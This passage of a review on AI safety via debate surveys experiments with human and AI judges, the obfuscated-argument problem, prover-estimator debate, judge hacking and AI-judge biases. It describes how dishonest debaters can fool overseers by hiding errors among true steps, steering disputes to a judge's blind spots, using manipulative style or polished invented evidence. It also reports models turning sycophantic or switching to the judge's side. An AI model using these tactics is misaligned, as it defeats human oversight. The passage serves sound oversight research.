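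Debate reached 70%, so it seems to have made judges not only stricter but also better at telling right advice from wrong, as it should if opponents expose errors. This estimate is rough because it assumes that a stricter judge would discount right and wrong advice by the same amount in log-odds.

Judges were also less likely to abandon a correct answer in debates than in consultancies. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer 40% of the time. Sceptical judges kept theirs 61% of the time, perhaps because people who distrust official advice are also harder for a chatbot to persuade.

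Rahman and colleagues had two AI models label the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Both models found conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of debates and about half of consultancies, while appeals to emotion were rare. This suggests that the arguments relied more on evidence than on rhetoric, though the labels don't measure how well they were written. The final version of the paper adds human judges on climate claims. Across the COVID-19 and climate claims, Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points, with the overall COVID-19 result at the top of that range.

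### Judges who start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less contentious subjects and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Each judge first said which of two general claims they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges held the false belief. Judges then chose between two more specific statements, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and chose again.

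The five experiments had 507 participants, but the main comparison was between 92 people who judged debates and 80 who judged consultancies. Debaters wrote up to 100 words in each of three turns. The judges had no verified quotations and weren't allowed to look anything up.

In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The honest debater described Concorde's commercial service. The opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The reply is neat, and its logic is sound if one accepts the false premise that there was no such service. A judge who has never heard of Concorde has to decide which of two confident accounts to believe.

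Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started well below chance, since so many of its members held a false belief. Judges with the true general belief went from 62% to 70%, and those with the false one went from 20% to 44%, still below half. Overall, 53 of the 92 debate judges finished with the correct answer, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

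Judges began at 41% accuracy, so if they had simply become unsure and answered again at random, their accuracy would have drifted up towards 50% without their learning anything. But judges who were wrong before the debate switched more often than those who were right (19 of 54, or 35%, compared with 4 of 38, or 11%), which counts against that explanation. In consultancy, judges who started wrong and those who started right were about equally likely to switch (41% and 44%). The debates evidently helped some judges tell a true account from a false one, although final accuracy was modest.

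Judges' confidence was a less reliable sign of their accuracy than it should have been. It rose by 10 points after debate and by 16 after consultancy, even though consultancy had not improved their accuracy.

After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different statement on the same technology, to see whether the correction carried over. These judges were right 58% of the time, against 51% on the statement they had judged before the debate. The researchers read this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

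### Juries and AI judges

A jury might correct the mistakes of individual judges. Carro and colleagues formed 72 three-person juries after the fact, each from people who had read the same debate. With majority voting, the juries' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. Most of that gain came from the debates, since individual judges in a similar pool were right about 61% of the time after reading them. Juries in which most members had started with the false general belief reached the right verdict 44% of the time, compared with 86% for the other juries.

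After a debate, some participants discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their confidence rose by another five points.

Combining verdicts worked much better for Khan and colleagues, whose judges' accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98% when up to six confidence-weighted verdicts decided each question. Voting removes mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but not those that judges share. These judges knew nothing about the stories beforehand, so they had no common misconception to overcome. If fluent prose misleads most people in the same way, adding more judges won't correct the mistake.

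Carro and colleagues gave the same kinds of debate to AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (p = .068), and Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had little to learn from the debates.

The researchers therefore used prompts to give some models the false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and raised that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the model to answer from its assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. A model that stuck to the falsehood may just have been following the first instruction.

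Panels of AI judges did not reliably improve accuracy either. Seven judges were no more accurate than three, and making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In discussions among seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 17% of the time and a wrong one only 9% of the time. In panels that combined different models and gave them personas, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The experiment can't show whether the models or the personas made the difference.

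### When both sides write equally well

In most of these comparisons, people judging debates were about ten points more accurate than people judging consultancies:

| Study | Who argued | Judges' accuracy without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
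| Rahman and colleagues (COVID-19) | GPT-4o | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

(For Carro and colleagues, the nine-point difference could easily be due to chance, given the size of the groups.)

Judges' accuracy varies much more across studies than the advantage of debate does. Accuracy was highest when judges could rely on verified quotations, which suggests that checkable evidence matters at least as much as having an opponent. The studies also differ in their questions, judges and debaters, so the table can't show how much each contributes.

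None of these studies isolates the effect of fluency. In each experiment with AI debaters and human judges, the same model argued both sides, so both sides probably wrote about equally well. That is a fair way to test debate, but it can't show what happens when the dishonest side writes better, or whether fluent prose on both sides hides errors that judges would have caught in plainer writing.

The two sides may not have argued equally well. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when defending a wrong answer, and they reduced this tendency by changing the prompts and picking wrong answers that were easier to defend. If the models still wrote a little less convincingly when lying, their style helped judges pick the right answer, and debate would lose some of its advantage with a model that writes as convincingly when lying as when telling the truth.

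Researchers could test the effect of fluency directly by rewriting finished debates in more polished prose while keeping every claim and quotation the same. Some judges would read versions with one side polished, and others would read versions with both sides polished. If judges' accuracy fell only when the dishonest side was more polished, that would suggest they favor the better-written side, whereas a drop when both sides were polished would suggest that polish makes errors harder to spot.

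## How the wrong side can still win a debate

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers at Brown University ran an experiment close to the one just proposed. They gave one side of a debate a manipulative style, left the other side plain, and measured how far people's verdicts moved. A dishonest debater can also win without the better style, by hiding an error in an argument so long that nobody finds it or by steering the dispute towards a point that judges reliably get wrong.

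### A more manipulative style on one side

The Brown researchers used four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a high-school quarterback goes missing, and the debaters argue over whether his mother is responsible or he staged his own disappearance. Two AI debaters worked from the full story, and each had three turns to describe the case, accuse its suspect and answer the other side. They could interpret the facts differently but not invent new ones. The judges knew only what the debaters told them.

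For each story, the researchers generated one plain debate and 16 rewritten versions, for 68 debates in all. In each rewritten version, an AI model had used one of four techniques to rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal. The researchers applied each technique to the side accusing the culprit in some versions and to the side accusing an innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit.

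| Technique | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards that side (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Changed where it placed information judges had already heard | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a straw man or a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
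| Length | Wrote more and added a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four combined | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined shift is statistically significant (p = .002), but none of the four techniques is significant on its own, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Length has the largest estimated effect, but the debaters who used it also had an extra reason to offer, so some of the effect may come from content.

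The combined figure compares a manipulated side with a plain one, so moving the manipulation to the other side would change verdicts by about 17 points. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the manipulated side gained about 0.35 in log-odds.

That gain matters most when the judge is nearly undecided, as these judges were, with only about 52% of their decisions correct overall. If the dishonest side gained the same 0.35 in a debate that judges would otherwise get right 88% of the time, as Khan and colleagues' judges did, accuracy would fall by only about four points. Clear evidence gives judges some protection against style, even if they never notice the style.

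The result doesn't show that falsehood has an advantage, because the researchers manipulated true and false sides equally often.

Two features of the design probably made the shift larger than it would be in a live debate. The researchers tried each rewritten debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none moved the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. This selects for manipulation that works, at least on machines. (A debater trained to win would go through a similar selection, so the 8.6 points may be a fair estimate for a debater that tries hard.)

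When the researchers rewrote one side, they also left the opponent's turns exactly as they were in the plain debate. The opponent was replying to an argument the judge never saw, so it couldn't point out newly added fallacies or translate the jargon. Debate is supposed to work because opponents do this. The experiment shows that the mere presence of a plain-spoken opponent doesn't cancel manipulation, but it doesn't show how much a direct reply would help.

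Nor did the researchers test fluency as such, since jargon makes text harder to read and a fallacy is a fault in the reasoning.

### Whether judges notice

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and on which side. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the technique. The 88 participants who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = .014).

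Perhaps noticing the manipulation led judges to discount it. But they answered the questions after giving their verdicts, and those who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Warning some judges beforehand would distinguish between these explanations.

Many participants also explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other considerations, such as motive or opportunity. In the quarterback story, for example, the mother claims that her son left his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but the lunch is in his locker at school, and neither debater can explain that away. But people who reason well may look for such evidence anyway, so the figures don't show that telling judges to look for it would make them more accurate.

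### Who speaks first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second (p < .001). If speaking order caused the whole 22-point gap, it mattered about as much as which side used a manipulative style, which made a difference of about 17 points.

However, the researchers fixed the speaking order within each story. The side accusing the culprit always went first in two stories and second in the other two, so comparing the speaking orders also means comparing different stories. The same figures would appear if order had no effect and the second pair of stories had more convincing innocent suspects, which could easily happen with only four stories.

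Speaking first could plausibly give a real advantage, because the first speaker introduces the case to a judge who knows nothing about it. But speaking last may also help. Carro and colleagues cite earlier research in which debates with alternating turns favoured the second speaker, who can respond to what the first has just argued. They therefore had both debaters write each turn without seeing the other's, and produced every debate in both orders. Producing both orders takes little effort and works whichever speaker has the advantage, because neither answer benefits from order on average.

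### An error hidden among true steps

Making both sides equally polished and swapping their order would remove these advantages, but would not help with an obfuscated argument, where the problem is the number of steps rather than their wording.

Suppose two debaters are arguing about whether 8,051 is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. It isn't, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. The dishonest debater, who has to argue that it is prime, starts by correctly saying that if it were not, it would have a prime factor no larger than 89. The debater then goes through all 24 primes up to 89, claiming that 2 does not divide 8,051, 3 does not, and so on. All 24 of these claims are true except the one about 83.

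An honest debater can make the same 24-step argument about 8,053, which really is prime, and every step is true.

A judge who checks three of the 24 steps at random has a one in eight chance of finding the error about 8,051. If all three steps are correct, a judge who began undecided should still think there is a 47% chance that the argument is flawed. To be 95% sure that it is sound, the judge would have to check 23 steps.

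Plainer prose would not help. The false statement, "83 does not divide 8,051", is already plain and is worded like the 23 true ones, so a judge completely immune to style would have the same difficulty.

The honest opponent can do the divisions for a number this small and point to 83. But no known method can find the factors of a 600-digit number in a reasonable time, and a widely used form of encryption depends on this for its security. A quick test can still show that such a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Both debaters can then know that the argument contains an error without knowing where it is. The honest debater can say only that each step is probably right and at least one is wrong, which a dishonest critic can also say about a sound argument.

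Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in 2020 while testing debate with human debaters and judges. Their *Debate update* uses factoring only as an illustration. They think an honest debater could answer the factoring argument by explaining that factors are hard to find, so failing to find any is weak evidence that there are none. They worried instead about physics problems involving an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, where sound and unsound arguments looked alike.

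To build an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would argue and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then defends it with further claims chosen the same way, and repeats the process for those claims. After ten such claims, a debater with a wrong answer is relying on about five false ones.

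The debater never needs to know which claims are false. A human judge who looks for signs of lying, such as hesitation or missing detail, may therefore find none, even if the debater is bad at lying.

Length doesn't distinguish these arguments from sound ones. Sound arguments for a layperson are also long, because an expert's shortcuts rest on experience that the layperson doesn't share. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments, each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. The debaters also gave similar probabilities for the individual claims at the bottom. In the largest disagreement, one side put a claim at nearly 100% and the other at 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, and that level of confidence is hard to reach.

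Barnes and Christiano were more successful against ordinary evasions. To stop debaters from changing the subject, they introduced a format in which each side states its claims and the debate moves to one disputed claim at a time. To stop debaters from making vague statements and reinterpreting them later, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. A dishonest debater then had to commit to one meaning or contradict itself. These rules make rhetoric less useful, but a debater can follow all of them and still present an argument with 23 true steps and one false one.

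It isn't clear how often this would happen with AI debaters. In free-form debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found the tactic less obviously useful because dishonest debaters had many easier ones. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) anticipated a related tactic, in which a losing debater deliberately complicates the debate to make the outcome more random, as losing players do in Go. Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, has since said that later oversight experiments were too underpowered to detect the problem. The story debates in the previous section were unlikely to reveal it because one well-chosen quotation was often enough to expose a false answer.

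### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one solution in 2024, called doubly-efficient debate, which requires the debater to write down the whole argument in a form that people can judge. An honest debater with limited computing power can always win under its rules, which was not true of the original debate proposal. The drawback is the length of the argument. An AI system that proposes a large change to some software, for example, has to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This loses much of the appeal of debate, in which the two sides go straight to the part they disagree about.

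*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol meant to keep that advantage. A prover breaks its answer into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a claim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover breaks that claim down in turn, and the process repeats until a claim is small enough for a person to judge.

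This means the honest side no longer has to find the false step. In the original recursive debate, an opponent who knew that 8,051 wasn't prime still had to do that, and couldn't. An estimator only has to give each of the 24 steps a 23/24 chance of being true, because it knows that exactly one is false but has no idea which. If the prover doesn't know where the error is either, it can only pick a step blindly. Suppose it bets that 23/24 is too low. It wins 1/24 of a point if the step is true, which happens 23 times in 24, and loses 23/24 of a point if it's false, so on average it gains nothing.

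If the number is 8,053 and a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities, every step is true and the prover wins 1/24 of a point each time. Over many debates, then, a prover earns more by defending true answers. (The full protocol also rewards the prover for catching inconsistencies between rounds, so that an estimator can't call the main claim unlikely and then rate all of its parts as nearly certain.)

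Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if its argument meets certain conditions. They also prove that an honest estimator can, on average, match any dishonest prover while using only moderately more computing power than the prover, even when the prover's argument is obfuscated. But the computing power the estimator needs grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim it has to rate in one round, so the prover must present only a few claims at a time, far fewer than twenty-four.

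The honest prover must meet demanding conditions. It must be able to answer correctly every smaller claim that might come up. Its argument must also be stable, so that small errors in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion much. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being overturned. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

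Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. The argument about 8,053 is much less stable. Its ρ is 24, because it fails if any one of its 24 steps does.

Stability also determines how much training the debaters need. If they break claims down over five rounds, they need on the order of ρ⁵ debates to get a useful signal, which is about 1,000 when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10.

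When an argument isn't stable enough, the protocol rejects it, even if it is true. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but this rule could exclude a lot of mathematics, where a single wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical claims and use the protocol for messier evidence. An early version of their main theorem defined stability in a way that made the proof fail, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

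The guarantees also assume that training finds the strategies the theory recommends, and the one attempt to test this went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover and estimator on questions about the QuALITY stories. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

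Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, rather than scale alone. Their results can't settle whether they're right, because models that can't yet break a claim into relevant parts can neither exploit the protocol nor benefit from it. The debates were also too short to contain a deeply hidden error, so the experiment didn't test the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

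### Points that judges reliably get wrong

However a protocol narrows a dispute, a person still has to judge the final claim, and the proofs assume that this judgment is correct. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore requires both a solution to obfuscated arguments and the good human input mentioned earlier. A judge who checked all 24 steps would find a hidden error, unless it was in a kind of step that they always misjudge.

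When Michael and colleagues examined debates between people that judges had got wrong, they found that the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition of the judge's in 29% of them, compared with 8% for rhetoric and style. Finding the error doesn't always help the honest side. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which an AI judge had chosen the wrong answer. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them, although the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw.

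In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, explains that such errors are worse in a debate than their frequency suggests because debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris and two co-authors develop the point in a paper on "judge hacking", which means gaining a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right.

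To see how much steering can matter, suppose a judge gets 95% of small claims right, and an honest debater presents a sound argument with 24 steps. If the protocol picks one step at random for the judge to check, the judge wrongly rejects it 5% of the time. But suppose a dishonest critic chooses the step and knows which kinds of claim this judge gets wrong. If those claims are scattered at random, there is a 71% chance that the argument contains at least one. The critic can then dispute that step and win without hiding anything, even if the honest debater explained it perfectly well.

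The critic can exploit the judge's errors only if they are predictable. If the judge erred at random, the critic would have no reason to prefer one step to another. A judge's preference for fluent prose would be predictable, and so would a common misconception about physics.

Voudouris proposes replacing the single judge with a jury, which helps if the jurors' errors are mostly unrelated. If nine jurors each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, the majority will be right 73% of the time. But on a point that misleads most people, each juror might have only a 40% chance of being right, and the majority will be right just 27% of the time, less often than a single juror.

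The jurors therefore need to make different mistakes, and a larger jury doesn't guarantee that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine AI judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect that to happen on fewer than one item in the whole test.

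No comparable figure exists for people reading debates. If the bias is a preference for easy, confident prose, an ordinary mix of people may not be diverse enough, because repetition, which has a related effect, makes claims more believable to both children and 80-year-olds. A jury chosen for differences in expertise might do better. In Hazra and colleagues' experiment, people with doctorates edited AI-written abstracts more heavily, and they might also catch more errors in a debate.

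## AI models as judges

People can't read every argument that AI systems produce, so other AI models do much of the judging. Many of these judges are weaker than the models they judge. They offer no protection against fluent prose if they accept the same well-written errors that people do. If they accept different errors, a debater can also win with arguments that wouldn't fool a person.

### Why weaker models do the judging

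In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the ratings that people supply in RLHF. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that human ratings are expensive and that developers usually collect them in advance, so the ratings may describe an earlier version of the model in training. An AI judge, they add, can rate each new answer as it appears.

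Small judges are also cheap. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized Chinese model, cost about 1.6 cents per verdict when judging programming answers, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 43 cents per verdict when judging logic puzzles. The tasks differ, but at those prices a million verdicts would cost about $16,000 with Qwen and $430,000 with Opus.

No stronger model can judge the strongest one, and it may rate its own answers too highly. Researchers also use weak models as stand-ins for people who may one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. This works only if the weak models and the people make similar mistakes.

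Small models can mark answers well under easy conditions. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had 16 of them judge 64,824 solutions to mathematics, science and commonsense questions, and made the task easier by giving them the correct answers. The best, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time when it gave a one-word verdict.

### Length, formatting and position

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they had written themselves. Newer measurements differ on how much of this bias remains.

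Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers that a fair judge should call a tie. In some pairs, the wording was the same, but one answer used markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and bullet points. In others, one answer was about 2.8 times as long without adding anything. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other answer, so a fair judge scores 0.

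| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people compared 30 of the markdown pairs and chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it for 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of these models favor formatted answers more than people do.

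The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. When Soumik cut one answer short, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they don't simply count words. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of 21 judges, found almost no preference for length. Every judge scored below 0.011 for this bias on answers from MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot conversations, though the audit warns against generalising from this one test. But in *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that read images as well as text were more easily swayed by length than by position, and some strongly favoured the longer answer.

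One possible explanation is that *MM-JudgeBias* and Soumik both used pairs of answers that said the same thing, so the judge had little besides style to compare. Ordinary answers differ in quality, and a judge that can see the difference doesn't need to rely on length. If so, style will matter most on questions where the judge can't tell which answer is right.

Soumik also found almost no preference based on an answer's position (0.04 at most). However, that test used two copies of the same answer, and any judge that detects this will call a tie. Position may matter more when two different answers are closely matched.

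### Evidence that sounds authoritative

Soumik didn't measure the effect of a confident or authoritative tone. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, came closer by giving models false evidence written to resemble credible journalism.

The researchers started with real news articles and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 distort each into a false claim. One copy of the model then drafted supporting evidence, such as an invented expert statement or a supposed leak. Another copy looked for anything in the evidence that conflicted with well-known facts, and a third rewrote the evidence to remove the conflict. The checking and rewriting continued for several rounds. The models being tested then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5.

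Without evidence, GPT-5 gave the subtlest false claims an average of 1.94. After one round of refinement it gave them 3.57, and after three rounds 3.91. Even for blatant falsehoods, the score rose from 1.19 to 2.86. Across all the models, belief in false claims rose by an average of 93.0%. (On a scale that starts at 1, the percentage is hard to interpret, and the scores themselves are more informative.)

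Not all evidence persuaded the models. Evidence from an older automated method slightly lowered GPT-5's belief in the subtle claims, to 1.72. Human experts found 89.5% of the refined evidence credible, so being persuaded by it may not be a weakness specific to machines.

The refinement changed content as well as style by removing the details that revealed the lie. A judge with no other source can reasonably believe consistent testimony from an apparent expert. Wan and colleagues also scored only false claims in these tests, so the results can't show whether judges were telling true claims from false ones or were generally inclined to accept or reject claims.

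### When one advocate argues better

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much a verdict depends on which model argues each side. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. In 24,000 simulated trials, AI judges read the facts and one argument for each side. Some of the 20 judges were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

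The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. If the judges had decided on the facts alone, each advocate would have won about half its cases against any other. Instead, the stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

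These verdicts aren't necessarily mistakes, because the cases have no agreed right answer and a judge should respond to a better argument. But the judges may be responding to how well an argument is written.

Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments the lawyers made in the real case. When a model with the summary faced the same model without it, the one with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, though its win rate was only 51% to 68%. So the judges responded to substance to some extent. But giving every advocate the summary hardly narrowed the gap between strong and weak ones. The strong advocates must have had some other advantage, which could be style or sounder reasoning from the same points.

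Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest. This may mean that AI judges respond to something that people don't value, but the evidence is weak because the graduates agreed on just 100 pairs, and chance alone would give about 90. In *Judge Dread?*, an article for Irish lawyers, Suttle (2026) notes that nobody knows whether human judges would be harder to sway in these cases.

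The advocates swayed GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning less than any other judge, but this seems to be because it couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one. It changed 58% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two arguments. When they gave it only an argument against its first decision, it reversed that decision 82% of the time.

Across the judges, swapping the order changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts. Some of those verdicts would have changed anyway, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger reasoning allowance gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two of its runs could therefore disagree up to about 15% of the time, so the 11% of its verdicts that changed after the swap may all be noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger allowance gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two of its runs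 would disagree at most 6% of the time. Swapping the order changed 18% of its verdicts, so order evidently influences some good judges.

Weaker judges were much more likely than stronger ones to change their decision after hearing only one side. All the judges from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral dropped their first decision more than 70% of the time after reading a single argument against it. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less than 20% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similarly low rate when the argument was presented by itself, but the rate rose to between 55% and 66% when the argument was presented as a user's reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a learned habit of agreeing with the user. A judge that hears two opposing advocates has no single user to agree with.

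### Arguing for what a model believes

Earlier experiments suggested that people argue less convincingly for answers they think are false. If models do the same, that would help judges a little. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this on 145 questions without agreed answers, many of them moral dilemmas. They counted an answer as a model's belief if the model kept giving it when they repeated and reworded the question. Four models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

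All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for and against its own belief, without knowing which was which, it generally preferred the arguments against. It rated them as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence.

This suggests that clear writing didn't decide the debates. The winning arguments may simply have been the ones the judge already agreed with. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same answer to a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. A debater that shared the judge's opinion would win more often when defending it, however well it wrote. Because the questions had no right answers, the experiment can't show whether this advantage would help judges find the truth. It gives firmer evidence that a judge can't expect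 a model's prose to get worse when the model argues against its beliefs.

Carro and colleagues also let debaters choose a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them. The models often switched to the judge's side. That is a bad sign for open consultancy, which depends on the model choosing the answer it has most reason to believe.

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in all but one of the six pairings.

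### Whether debate helps a weak judge

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study was the first broad comparison of debate, consultancy and direct answering with weak AI judges. Debate beat consultancy in which a single AI argued for an assigned answer. This held on every type of task, from questions about a story the judge couldn't see to questions about images. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped consistently only on the questions about a hidden story.

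They also let the advocate choose its answer. In open consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, judges accepted right answers slightly less often than in consultancy and wrong answers much less often. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Having an opponent helped, but these results don't show when it would help a judge who could already see all the information.

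In a study by Elasky and colleagues, a model called the proposer solves a problem, and a critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees. The two then argue for two rounds, and a weaker judge, which sees the full problem and solution, decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

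The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. A solution counted as correct if it passed hidden tests or matched an exact answer.

Their main measure, macro-F1, prevents a judge from scoring well just by always agreeing. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, FP the number of times it gave it wrongly, and FN the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts them all. Its accuracy is 74%, but its F1 is 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

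Debate raised macro-F1 in three of the five pairings. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for consultancy and the figure after it is for debate.

| Debater and judge | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B (code) | 14.0 | 95% → 95% | 61% → 33% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (puzzles) | 14.0 | 99% → 100% | 49% → 22% | 88% → 91% |
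| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (puzzles) | 15.7 | 96% → 99% | 70% → 47% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B (code) | 1.4 (not significant) | 93% → 95% | 42% → 42% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 (not significant) | 84% → 88% | 38% → 43% | 67% → 53% |

(The acceptance rates are approximate. Elasky and colleagues report errors as a share of all verdicts, and on that basis wrong acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points in the three successful pairings. Dividing by the share of solutions that were wrong gives the rates here. The last column covers only verdicts that were right.)

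In the three successful pairings, judges accepted far fewer wrong solutions and no fewer right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. A judge who accepted every solution would have been wrong 26% to 40% of the time, while verdicts after debate were wrong 8% to 19% of the time.

Without a critic, the proposer's defence could push a judge towards acceptance. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only a solution, it accepted about 65% of the right ones and 41% of the wrong ones. After it read the proposer's defence as well, it accepted 96% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The defence helped the judge recognise right solutions, and its total errors fell, but the defence also made wrong solutions look better.

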